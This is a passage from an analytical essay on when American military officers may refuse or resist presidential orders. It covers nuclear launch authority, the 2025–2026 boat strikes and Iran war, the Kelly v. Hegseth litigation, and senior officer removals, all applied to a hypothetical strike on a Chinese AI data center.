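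In *Beyond the Resignation Debate* (2015), Jim Golby, then an Army major on the Joint Staff, calls this a misreading. He argues that the chiefs failed earlier, when they did not give candid advice. His example is General Harold Johnson, the Army chief of staff, who considered resigning because he thought the president's policy was wasting lives. Johnson reportedly planned to hold a press conference afterward, but he did not resign. Historians disagree about how forcefully he had objected within the government to the policy on mobilizing the reserves. According to McMaster, Johnson also deliberately misled members of Congress because he believed he owed allegiance "principally to the President".

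If that account is right, Johnson still had lawful ways to resist when he considered resigning. Members of Congress were questioning the chiefs, and answering truthfully might have had more effect than a press conference.

Kohn argues in *Always Salute, Never Resign* (2009) that resignation threatens both military professionalism and national security. A president who expects generals to quit in public may choose them for loyalty or withhold information from them. Feaver adds in *Resign in Protest?* (2017) that officers can already advise within the chain of command. If civilians reject the advice, he thinks the country is exceedingly unlikely to gain from a civil-military crisis staged to publicize the disagreement.

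Two writers defend a narrower practice. Don Snider, an emeritus professor at West Point, argues that a profession needs moral autonomy, so officers have a small protected space for dissent, which can include resignation. James Dubik, a retired lieutenant general with a doctorate in philosophy, would let officers follow their consciences if they leave quietly and do not threaten or embarrass anyone.

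Golby doubts that either version would work. If a top general left in the middle of a controversial war, the news would leak at once, and the president's opponents would demand explanations. He also thinks Dubik's standard, whether a policy wastes lives, is too loose, because a general could accuse any president who sent fewer troops than requested of wasting lives. If the standard belongs to the whole profession, as Snider argues, officers would presumably have to disobey together, which is much worse for civilian control.

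Supporters of resigning in protest fairly reply that silence also has political effects, because the public may assume that the generals agree. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) describes resignation as a way for flag officers (generals and admirals) to declare their own values and those of their profession when working behind the scenes is no longer enough. In surveys that Golby cites, the share of veterans who agreed that a senior officer should resign in protest over an unwise order rose from 27 percent in 1999 to 59 percent in 2014.

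Public resignation is a poor way to stop a secret strike, whatever its merits in a long war. A commander who explained the reason before the strike would warn China, put American aircrews in more danger, and risk prison for disclosing the plan. If the commander waited until afterward, the data center would already be destroyed. A private threat to resign might work better, because no president wants to lose a top commander just before an attack. But Kohn, Feaver and Golby object most strongly to this kind of pressure, because it lets generals use their prestige as a veto.

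### Widmar's advice to retire

After the lawmakers' video of November 2025 about illegal orders, Caine asked his legal counsel, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, how a commander should respond to such an order. Bertrand and Cohen report in *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire* that Widmar said commanders who were unsure should consult their lawyers and, if they decided the order was unlawful, consider asking to retire. He advised against resigning in protest, which people might see as a political act, and against picking a fight to get fired. CNN's sources said that he did not mention a duty to disobey. The Joint Staff declined to comment.

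Maurer, the retired judge advocate, said that the advice, as CNN described it, reflected a misunderstanding of the duty. An officer who is confident an order is unlawful should try to persuade the superior to drop or change it and, if that fails, disobey the order and report it through the chain of command. He also warned that retirement can permanently keep an officer from speaking out, because military retirees remain subject to the Uniform Code, which punishes some speech that the Constitution protects for civilians. The Pentagon had by then begun investigating Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who appeared in the lawmakers' video.

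Two months earlier, Feaver and Heidi Urben, a former Army intelligence officer, had made a similar-sounding recommendation, but for officers who oppose a policy. They wrote that "quiet quitting", by which they meant retiring, lets officers with professional objections leave without directly challenging civilian control. They also wanted officers to speak up when the military's professional values were at risk, even if it got them fired.

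Widmar's advice seems to apply the conventions for bad policies to illegal orders. It has some support, since Golby reports that Kohn and Feaver accept two proper responses to an illegal order, which are disobeying it and asking for reassignment or retirement. Retirement keeps the officer from taking part in a crime, but it doesn't make the victims safer if the next officer obeys, and an officer who retires quietly may leave that successor unaware that anyone objected. This was a practical concern, because Admiral Alvin Holsey of Southern Command was already leaving after his command had raised legal concerns about the boat strikes.

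Widmar also reportedly advised that only the Office of Legal Counsel could decide whether the president's orders were legal. He relied on a February 2025 executive order that makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. On that view, unless the strike was patently illegal, the commander in the data center case could not treat it as unlawful, even if the command's own lawyers did.

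Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, proposes that Congress create a statutory safe harbor for senior commanders who defy apparently lawful orders to use force in ways that might violate civil liberties at home. The proposal is about domestic deployments, so it would not protect a commander who refused to bomb a data center in China.

### "Can we?" and "should we?"

On June 11, 2026, Caine told graduates of the National Defense University in Washington that military leaders should answer the question "can we do this?" but not "should we do this?" He said of the second question, "we don't do that in our business".

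Maurer replied in August in Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026). He agreed that civilians must decide whether to start or end a war, but argued that legality is part of the "can we" question because the law limits an operation just as a shortage of munitions does. Congress gave the chairman a lawyer whose advice must be independent, and the planning doctrine the chairman publishes treats domestic and international law as constraints on any plan.

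His second point is more open to dispute. He thinks senior officers should help with parts of the "should we" question, as long as they do not undermine the president's choice. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that he regarded them as "more than military men" and expected them to help fit military needs into the wider situation. The historian Eliot Cohen found that successful wartime leaders had a "dialogue of unequals" with their generals, who argued frankly and left the decision to the civilians. Risa Brooks, a political scientist, warns that officers who think of themselves as apolitical can miss the political effects of what they do.

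Caine's reticence has a practical defense, because a chairman whom the president has stopped consulting cannot correct any mistakes. According to Bertrand and colleagues, Caine believes that one of his predecessors, General Mark Milley, lost influence by clashing with Trump. Critics think Caine gives up too much. AlterNet's *Military experts fear top general is ceding key strategy to Trump* (May 2026) relayed a New York Times report that military experts were worried about Caine leaving Trump to identify the Iran war's "center of gravity", the enemy's main source of strength.

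How officers answer "can we do this?" depends heavily on what "this" means. If it means hitting a Chinese data center, the answer is probably yes, and the conversation ends there. If it means stopping China's AI project, officers would have to explain how good the intelligence is, whether the developers could resume work at another site, and what China could hit in return. Even on Caine's view, those are professional military judgments, and they are the ones most likely to expose a mistaken order. Only the decision about whether the danger from the AI project justifies risking war is clearly a matter for civilians.

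### A written record of constitutional concerns

The most recent proposal would give officers an option between obeying silently and leaving. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, September 2026) argues for a duty of "deliberative friction". An officer with a credible constitutional concern about a lawful order would put the concern in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general. The authorized decision-maker would still decide whether the operation went ahead.

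Shulkitas worries about what he calls constitutional corrosion, the use of lawful powers to disable an independent institution or to turn loyalty to the Constitution into loyalty to a person or party. He compares it to welding a warship's hull, where each seam looks unimportant and the purpose becomes clear only when the ship is finished. One officer may see only one of the orders involved, but inspectors general and Congress could look for a pattern across many reports. *The Good Officer* (Dehn 2022) describes a related danger, that Office of Legal Counsel opinions can help a president use real powers in ways that undermine constitutional values.

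The proposal respects civilian control better than Milburn's does. An officer who wrongly disobeys may wreck a necessary operation, while a mistaken memo only takes up some of the government's time. The proposal also requires more of officers than current whistleblower law, which protects those who report but does not specify when they must. Its weakness is that it depends on an inspector general independent enough to keep the record and pass it on.

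The proposal would only partly cover a strike on an AI project. The commander could properly record that the president was starting a war without Congress. Doubts about the intelligence, or about whether China would retaliate, are not constitutional concerns, so the commander would have to raise them in an ordinary objection to the secretary. Because Shulkitas leaves control of execution with the decision-maker, the strike could go ahead before anyone read the memo.

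## Would American commanders refuse a nuclear order?

Two generals who led U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, have said publicly that they would refuse an illegal order to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to do so, because no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. American officers have talked more openly about refusing nuclear orders than about refusing any other kind, but their statements are evidence only of their intentions and their understanding of the law.

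### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. Crews learned how to confirm that a launch order was authentic, and Hering asked his instructor how he could know that the order came from a sane president. He had assumed that checks prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim, according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*. The instructor told him to put the question in writing. In his letter, part of which he read aloud on Radiolab (2017), Hering said he was unsure whether he might someday have to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order".

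The Air Force removed him from training and discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. When he contested this, a board of inquiry found that he had no need to know the answer.

Hering had not refused an order or said that he would. The discharge was administrative, so no court considered whether his question had legal merit. The Air Force had a practical reason to react as it did, since missiles that must launch within minutes are a poor deterrent if the crews stop to consider the president's state of mind. But it punished an officer for asking about the limits of obedience. Ron Rosenbaum, who tells Hering's story in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), thinks the question has no good answer.

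Officials have since said that people of higher rank should decide whether an order is legal. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, told senators in 2017 that the system is designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant in a launch center from making that decision. He said the burden belongs to the four-star officers and the secretary of defense.

### Schlesinger's reported instruction

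The best-known story of someone obstructing a nuclear order dates from 1974, when President Richard Nixon was close to resigning over Watergate. In one version, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to check with Schlesinger before carrying out the president's military orders. In another, he told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear launch order. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, gives both versions in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* and notes that the historical record is contested. Nixon left office without ordering a launch, so the reported instruction was never tested by a nuclear order.

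Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence about whether officers would refuse a nuclear order. Schlesinger was a civilian, and officers who checked with him would have been following their civilian superior's instructions. His legal authority was also doubtful, because a secretary of defense can insist on being informed but cannot overrule the president. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, explains in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that nobody has to approve a president's nuclear order and the secretary does not confirm it. Advisers can only try to talk the president out of it. An officer who delayed a valid order while looking for Schlesinger might have been disobeying the commander in chief.

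### Kehler's testimony and Hyten's remarks

In November 2017, after President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on who can order a nuclear attack. It was the first hearing on the subject by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. The main military witness was Robert Kehler, a retired Air Force general who had led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013.

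The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) records Kehler's testimony that the military does not blindly follow orders and that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons as it does to any other. Senator Benjamin Cardin asked whether he would disobey a presidential order for a nuclear first strike that failed the legal test of proportionality, and Kehler said yes. He also agreed that he would have to make his own judgment even if the White House told him the strike was legal.

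Kehler's answers became less definite as the questions became more practical. Senator Bob Corker asked about an unexpected order given without any discussion at the National Security Council. Kehler did not say that this would make the order illegal. Senator Ron Johnson asked what he would do if the usual process had not been followed. Kehler said he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler replied, "I do not know exactly."

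Kehler had warned that much about the system was secret, which might explain some vague answers, but here he said he did not know, though he had held the job for almost three years. When asked what legal standard an officer should use to decide whether a strike is proportionate, he also could not say. He described no procedure that would settle a dispute between a president who considered an order legal and a commander who did not.

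McKeon suggested that if a commander refused, the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, McKeon said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander". He added that this would be a constitutional crisis. The crisis might not stop the launch, however, since a replacement could take command while lawyers and members of Congress were still arguing.

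Two senators drew opposite lessons from the testimony. Marco Rubio worried about "bunker lawyers" and activists in the ranks who would disobey any order they disagreed with. He pointed out that when voters choose a president, they consider whether to trust the candidate with nuclear weapons. Edward Markey thought the country should not rely on generals to object, because the president had picked nearly everyone who would be in a position to do so. Markey's argument seems stronger for the years since 2025, when the administration has removed many senior officers.

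Senator Cory Booker later asked Kehler in writing for cases from the previous 50 years in which American officers had refused orders they considered unlawful. Kehler did not know of any case in which someone had intentionally given officers an unlawful order. He knew of many in which lawyers and commanders had raised and resolved legal problems before anyone issued the order. This fits the pattern of conventional strikes, where legal review changes plans more often than refusal does.

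Four days after the hearing, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, went a little further. According to the transcript of the Halifax International Security Forum (2017), he said officers were not stupid and thought about this a lot. For 20 years, his training on the law of armed conflict had included the My Lai massacre, and he said an officer who carries out an unlawful order could go to jail for life. He said he would tell the president if an order was illegal. He expected the president would then ask what would be legal, and the command would offer other options.

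Many news reports presented this as a promise to refuse. The moderator suggested that Hyten would say no, but Hyten himself described a negotiation in which the president gives way. He did not discuss what would happen if the president insisted. According to commentary published with the transcript, he left as much unclear as Kehler had, including how often and how formally his command had discussed the possibility.

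Both generals based their position on the law of armed conflict. Neither promised to refuse a nuclear strike if the president had no right to start the war. Kehler agreed that officers would ask whether an attack had legal authority, but he said it was up to Congress to "hammer out" the limits of the president's power.

### Plans that lawyers have already reviewed

Lawyers approve most nuclear options long before any president chooses one. Kehler said his legal advisers took part in every step of preparing them. If sensors detected incoming missiles, the president and commanders would turn to what he called a playbook, with the legal questions already settled. They would have little time for anything else, since Kehler put the warning time at about 30 to 40 minutes for a land-based missile from Europe or Asia and less than 15 minutes for one from a submarine.

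An order that does not match a prepared option requires new planning. Kehler said that lawyers apply the same standards in a crisis but work faster. Peter Feaver, who also testified, distinguished between the military waking the president to report an attack and the president waking the military to demand a strike. When the president starts the process, he needs many people to cooperate, and they would ask why he wants the strike. Feaver thought this would slow the president down.

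Booker raised a case in between in his written questions, in which a president picks an option from the playbook in circumstances that planners had not imagined. He asked whether there would then be any legal review. Kehler answered that lawyers had already reviewed every option, and that further discussion would be appropriate if the situation was "completely different" from those they had considered.

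That standard seems too strict, because the expected military advantage and the number of civilians nearby can change greatly without the situation becoming completely different. A plan to destroy a missile base might be lawful when the base is about to launch and unlawful when it is empty. Advance review can establish that a target is military and that planners chose a suitable weapon, but not that the president has a right to attack on a particular day.

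Advance review also makes it harder to object later. A commander who calls a playbook option illegal contradicts his own command's lawyers, possibly including those who advised him when he approved it. He would need to explain what has changed, perhaps within minutes.

### General Milley's calls and instructions

Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the last months of Trump's first term, did more than talk about hypothetical orders, but what he did is disputed. The most dramatic account is in *Peril*, a 2021 book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa.

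Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* that General Mark Milley twice called General Li Zuocheng of China's People's Liberation Army to reassure him that the United States would not attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the book also says Milley told Li he would warn him before any attack. Milley confirmed the calls under oath. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) gives the dates as October 30, 2020, and January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol. Milley testified that he had coordinated the October call with Secretary of Defense Mark Esper, and the January call, which the Chinese had requested, with the office of Esper's acting successor, Christopher Miller. Intelligence had suggested that China feared an American attack. Task & Purpose reported that Milley denied he would tip off an enemy.

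If Milley's account is accurate, the calls were ordinary military diplomacy, and he had civilian approval for them. A promise to warn China of a real attack would be much harder to defend, because it would put American forces at risk and undermine a decision that belongs to the president.

The dispute over Milley's instructions in the Pentagon is more relevant to refusal. On January 8, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called him, worried that Trump might order a nuclear launch. In testimony transcribed by Rev (2021), Milley said he told her that the president has sole authority to launch but "doesn’t launch them alone", and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He assured her that there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch.

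Milley then met with senior officers who staffed the Pentagon's command center. Woodward and Costa wrote that he told them to follow the launch procedure no matter what anyone else said, and that he was part of that procedure. Talking Points Memo's *The Biggest Takeaways From Milley’s Fiery Senate Testimony* summarizes their book as saying he would be "involved" in any launch decision. Milley described the meeting as a refresher on existing procedures and said he had told Miller about Pelosi's call.

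Milley's legal defense was that the chairman is outside the chain of command but in the "chain of communication". Presidential and Defense Department directives include the chairman in nuclear decisions so that the president is fully advised. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021) confirm in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* that department guidelines include the chairman in the discussion before a decision. In a memo described in CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021), Milley denied trying to change the process, usurp authority or insert himself into the chain of command.

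Republicans in Congress accused Milley of doing that. At a hearing that CNN (2021) broadcast, Senator Roger Wicker raised the allegation that Milley had told combatant commanders to report back to him, though they answer to the president through the secretary of defense. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) wrote to the secretary requesting transcripts of Milley's calls to China, and questioned whether he respected the chain of command.

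The public evidence does not settle whether the officers in the command center were supposed to carry out a valid order if they could not reach Milley. If they were, he had only reminded them to include him, which the directives appear to support. If they were supposed to wait for him, he had turned his right to advise into a veto, which Congress deliberately withheld from the chairman. Trump gave no nuclear order, so neither Milley nor the officers refused one.

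There is much less evidence for a similar story about General Dan Caine, Milley's second successor. In April 2026, during the Iran war, retired CIA analyst Larry Johnson said on a podcast that Caine had reportedly blocked Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House called the claim baseless, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Denies Claim Trump Sought Access To Nuclear Codes* (2026). Payne's *Fact Check* (2026) found no credible report of such an incident, and Johnson wrote that he had no confirmation.

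Goldsmith, writing earlier in the war, doubted that officers would invoke the law to stop Trump from using nuclear weapons. He expected government lawyers to approve whatever the president wanted. An officer could still refuse without a legal excuse, at the risk of dismissal or court-martial, but Goldsmith noted that the government built the launch system to prevent that kind of resistance.

### Betts and Waxman's proposal

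In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, published five days after the 2017 hearing, Columbia University professors Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed a way to avoid depending on disobedience. They warned that a president might order a first strike without enough thought and the military might simply comply, but also that officers might refuse a launch order because they doubted it was authentic or objected to it on moral or other grounds. They acknowledged that a refusal might seem desirable, but they considered disobedience without clear legal backing unreliable and very damaging to civilian control.

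Under their proposal, officers would need two certificates before carrying out a nuclear first strike. The secretary of defense or a designee would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply when the country was under attack. The president could adopt the procedure voluntarily, or Congress could impose it.

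Kehler said he would have judged the legality of an order himself, with his lawyers' help. Under the proposal, a commander could lawfully refuse an order simply because a certificate was missing. The certificates would also help protect against false orders from hackers or a rogue aide.

Betts and Waxman expected strong objections that the plan interferes with the president's powers as commander in chief. They answered that it helps ensure that officers properly carry out the president's commands, and that the attorney general's certificate saves Congress from having to define when a president may use nuclear weapons alone. The second answer is a persuasive solution to the drafting problem, but the constitutional problem remains, because a secretary who withheld a certificate from a genuine order would block the president, whatever the law's purpose. At the hearing, McKeon had opposed a similar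 requirement for the vice president's consent, and said he could not find a principled way to limit the commander in chief's power within the executive branch.

Other critics worried about deterrence. Kehler warned that Congress could not foresee every scenario, and that allies might lose confidence in American protection. Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) stresses that the existing system has helped deter nuclear war for more than seventy years. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* rejects both the certificates and a bill in Congress that would ban a first strike unless a declaration of war expressly allowed it. The exemption for enemy attacks partly addresses this concern, but a false warning of incoming missiles could make the exemption seem to apply.

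A more basic weakness is that the president appoints and can fire both officials. If Goldsmith is right about how government lawyers behave, the attorney general would sign the certificate, which would make a bad order harder to refuse. The plan would work best against an impulsive order, because two more people would first have to agree to it.

The proposal has not become law. In *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher writes that the president can still order a launch without consulting anyone, though she thinks limits on a first strike are possible.

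### What carries over to strikes on AI infrastructure

Kehler said that the same principle applied to any order, nuclear or not. A commander told to bomb a Chinese data center could therefore promise, as Kehler and Hyten did, to refuse an illegal order. Like theirs, that promise would not cover an order that was mistaken but legal, and the president could replace the commander.

In his testimony on North Korea, McKeon said he did not think that merely possessing a nuclear weapon able to reach the United States counted as an imminent attack, and he thought the president would need approval from Congress to strike first. An unfinished AI model would be even harder to call an imminent attack. The president would be initiating a strike on one rather than responding to a military warning, so officers would usually have time to ask questions.

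But a strike on a data center would be much harder to recognize as illegal. A nuclear attack near a city could kill hundreds of thousands of civilians, and any commander would see that it raised a question of proportionality. A few conventional missiles fired at a data center at night might kill a handful of people. Both generals said they would object on the basis of the law of armed conflict, but that objection might be weak or unavailable against such a strike.

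Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, but presidents delegate some authority over other operations to the secretary of defense and combatant commanders. Certificates designed for the rare decision to use nuclear weapons would be awkward to require for every missile strike or cyber operation. Congress could require them only for preventive attacks on another nuclear power. The objection that they would cause delay would then carry little weight, because no warheads would be on their way. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion is already close to the attorney general's certificate, but a commander cannot refuse an order just because there is no such opinion.

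Nuclear planners have had decades to prepare and review their options. Plans for attacking AI projects are probably much newer, if they exist, so lawyers would have to settle many legal questions during the crisis. They could start earlier if the Pentagon follows the Center for a New American Security's advice to rehearse an intervention against China's AI program. Rehearsal would give them time to find problems, such as weak evidence that a building serves the military. It could also produce a set of approved strike plans, and a commander who objected to one during a crisis would have to explain why his lawyers' earlier approval no longer applied.

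## What happened when the legality of the boat strikes and the Iran war was questioned?

Military lawyers reportedly objected to the strikes on alleged drug boats, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly warned of the risks of attacking Iran. Both operations went ahead. There is no public record of a senior officer refusing an order in either one. Most accounts of what officers said in private come from anonymous sources, and a refusal inside a classified operation could have stayed secret.

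### The boat strikes and their legal basis

On September 2, 2025, American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs, killing 11 people. By November 30, 2026, the military had disclosed 73 such strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The military carried out another on December 5. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) puts the death toll at at least 248. The administration has published little evidence that the boats carried drugs.

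The Coast Guard used to stop boats like these and arrest the crews, and it was still doing so in the eastern Pacific in late 2025. To justify killing the crews instead, the administration told Congress on October 2, 2025, that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, some of which President Trump had designated terrorist organizations. Bertrand and Cohen report that the Office of Legal Counsel had concluded in September that the strikes were legal because the boats posed an imminent threat. Its opinion is classified. The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that the office had also advised that troops who took part would not face prosecution.

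The legality of the boat strikes depends almost entirely on whether there is a real armed conflict. In an armed conflict, troops may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Outside one, they may kill only to stop an immediate danger to life, and firing a missile at a suspected smuggler would ordinarily be murder. VanLandingham's argument that orders to fight an illegal war are not orders to commit crimes is much weaker for the boat strikes than for the Iran war, because it assumes a genuine armed conflict and targets who are fighters.

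James Baker, the former chief judge of the highest military court, doubted there was such a conflict. At the October 2025 event, he said that the government seemed to be "reverse engineering" its justification and that he saw neither an armed group nor sustained fighting, according to Defense One. Maurer writes that most expert commentators have concluded that the strikes are illegal. Pentagon officials have privately acknowledged to lawmakers that they do not know the identity of everyone aboard before they fire. They need only confirm a link to a cartel or criminal group.

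### The second strike on September 2

The first attack left two survivors in the water with the wreckage. Admiral Frank Bradley, who directed the mission as head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered another strike, which killed them. On November 28, CNN and The Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told commanders to kill everyone aboard. Hegseth called the reporting false. The White House said Hegseth had authorized Bradley to conduct the strikes and Bradley had acted lawfully. Bradley told lawmakers in closed briefings on December 4 that he had received no order to kill everyone.

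Lawmakers who watched the video that day disagreed about what it showed. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, described two people in clear distress on a destroyed vessel. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said he saw two men trying to turn over a boat full of drugs so that they could stay in the fight.

If Himes is right, the second strike closely matched one of the *Law of War Manual*'s examples of a clearly illegal order, which is to fire on the shipwrecked. Cotton's description would support a defense only if the men were still taking part in hostilities, and trying to save a capsized boat and its cargo is weak evidence that they were. Maurer thinks the men were plainly no threat and that nobody should have obeyed an order to kill them. He adds that if Hegseth gave the order attributed to him, it was an order to show "no quarter", meaning to leave no survivors, and Bradley had a duty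 to disobey it.

Who had the duty to refuse depends on what Hegseth said, which is disputed. If Bradley's account is accurate, he gave the order himself rather than obeying an unlawful one from above, and the duty to refuse it fell on the subordinates who fired. Nobody has reported that any of them objected.

The military handled a later case differently. After a strike on October 16 left two survivors, the Navy picked them up, and the government sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia. The reason for the change is not public, though someone may have concluded that the outcome of the September strike must not happen again. There is no public sign that anyone has been charged over that strike.

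### The lawyers' doubts and Admiral Holsey's retirement

Citing anonymous sources, NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command had warned in August that the planned boat strikes could be unlawful killings. More senior officials, including some at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reportedly overruled him. If this is accurate, a lawyer raised the right question before any officer had an order to refuse, but his advice failed because the Justice Department could override it.

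His commander was Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led American forces in Latin America and the Caribbean. In October 2025, some six weeks after the first strike, Hegseth announced that Holsey would leave by the end of the year, about a year into a posting that normally lasts three.

Accounts differ on why Holsey left. According to sources who spoke to Bertrand and colleagues, Hegseth held a tense meeting with Holsey and Caine that fall and complained that Holsey was not moving quickly or aggressively enough against traffickers. Hegseth also said he was not getting the information he needed. Southern Command worried that the operations were unlawful, and Caine stayed largely quiet. In this account, Hegseth forced Holsey out. Maurer writes instead that Holsey had reservations and chose to retire early, perhaps influenced by his legal counsel. Holsey has not publicly explained his departure, but Senator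 Jack Reed said after a classified call in December that Holsey had described it as a personal decision.

Holsey is the closest example of a senior officer refusing, but none of these accounts describes him declining to carry out a strike. Strikes continued in his region while he was still in command. Caine later presided over his retirement ceremony and praised him warmly, which some officials took as a subtle protest against Hegseth's decision.

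The boat strikes continued after Holsey left. Maurer counts at least 35 in the last four months of 2025, and the military disclosed about the same number over the following eleven months, so the pace fell considerably in 2026. Legal doubts, the war with Iran or a drop in smuggling by sea might have contributed, but no public evidence shows which did.

### The lawmakers' video and the attempts to punish it

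On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had all served in the military or the intelligence agencies released their video about illegal orders. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told service members, "You can refuse illegal orders." The six did not name any particular order. Trump called for their arrest and later suggested they should be executed. His press secretary said afterward he had not meant it.

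The administration tried to punish them in two ways. First, prosecutors sought a criminal indictment, but a grand jury did not approve it. *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), a timeline by States United, which represents former military leaders in the case, dates the news of that failure to February 10, 2026.

The second was military discipline against Kelly, who is still subject to the Uniform Code as a retired officer. In January 2026 Hegseth formally censured him and began proceedings that could lower his retired rank. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Kelly sued a week later. On February 12 Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the punishment.

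The government relied on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let the Army punish Captain Howard Levy, a serving doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*, Leon answered that no court had applied such limits on speech to retired service members and that his would not be the first. He thought Hegseth's action threatened the liberties of millions of military retirees.

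The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 7. Justice Department lawyers argued that Kelly had in effect counseled troops to disobey lawful orders. Judge Nina Pillard replied that the video was about the duty to refuse illegal orders, "something that's taught at Annapolis to every cadet" (Reason, 2026). She and Judge Florence Pan seemed likely to side with Kelly, while Judge Karen Henderson appeared sympathetic to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The court does not appear to have ruled since, so Leon's injunction would still be in force.

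Congress has not punished Hegseth either. In November 2026, the House shelved Republican Representative Thomas Massie's attempt to impeach him over allegations that included retaliation against Kelly (Murray, 2026, *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*).

Kelly has won so far, but his victory would help a serving officer very little. Leon protected a retiree's right to talk about the duty to refuse. He did not decide whether the boat strikes were lawful, and his reasoning leaves *Parker v. Levy* in place for people on active duty. Former military leaders who opposed the punishment warned that it would discourage other retirees from speaking. The same pressure could affect serving officers, who watched the secretary of defense pursue a senator for repeating something the military teaches its cadets.

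### General Caine and the war with Iran

Caine's reported warnings before the February 2026 attack on Iran were about its complexity and the danger to American troops. CNN interviewed ten current and former officials for its account. In a Situation Room meeting that month, according to unnamed sources, he could not predict what would happen if the United States tried to overthrow Iran's government. He had seemed more confident about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president.

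A Joint Staff spokesman said that Caine confidentially gives the president a full range of options, with the risks of each, and does not advocate for any one of them. While Caine was raising concerns, he was assembling the largest American force in the Middle East since the invasion of Iraq.

None of these reported warnings was about the law, and an order to bomb an Iranian missile site was not an order to commit a crime even if the war was unconstitutional. The opening of the war is therefore better evidence of how officers advise a president than of whether they would refuse an unlawful order. Caine appears to have told the president, or at least his colleagues, that the attack might go badly, and the president decided to accept the risk.

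In the weeks before the April ceasefire, Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants if the country did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. A government may not treat a whole electricity system as one target. An officer would therefore recognize an order to destroy every plant as unlawful far more easily than an order to disable one substation beside a military data center.

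It is not publicly known whether any officer objected to these threats, or whether planners ever turned them into orders. Officers cannot refuse a public threat until it becomes an order, and presidents sometimes make threats only to bargain. Gettys reports in *Botched Hegseth impeachment may have handed Democrats a sharper weapon* that four of Massie's articles of impeachment concerned Iran and accused Hegseth of violating war powers and failing to protect civilians. The House shelved the articles without deciding whether the accusations were true.

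### The removals of senior officers

By September 2026, at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian defense leaders had left or lost their jobs under Hegseth, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* (2026). On September 30, Hegseth said the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals. That figure includes both abolished posts and firings, so it greatly overstates how many officers he dismissed over a disagreement.

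The table lists some of the most prominent departures other than those of the judge advocates general. Most of the details come from *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026).

| Date | Officer and post | Stated or reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Hegseth called him honorable but "not the right man for the moment" |
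| April 2025 | Vice Admiral Shoshana Chatfield, representative to NATO's military committee | The Pentagon cited a loss of confidence in her ability to lead |
| August 2025 | Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | His agency had played down the damage from the June 2025 strikes on Iran, contradicting Trump |
| Fall 2025 | Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, the Joint Staff's director of strategy and plans | Hegseth reportedly accused him of leaking, and McGee had reportedly voiced concerns about the boat strikes |
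| October 2025 | Admiral Alvin Holsey, Southern Command | Accounts conflict |
| April 2026 | General Randy George, Army chief of staff | The Pentagon announced his immediate retirement weeks into the Iran war |
| 2026 | General Chris Donahue, head of the Army in Europe and Africa | He announced his departure after 18 months, as the Pentagon planned changes to its deployments in Europe |
| October 2026 | Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, McGee's successor on the Joint Staff | The reason is unclear, though an anonymous source cited a lack of confidence |

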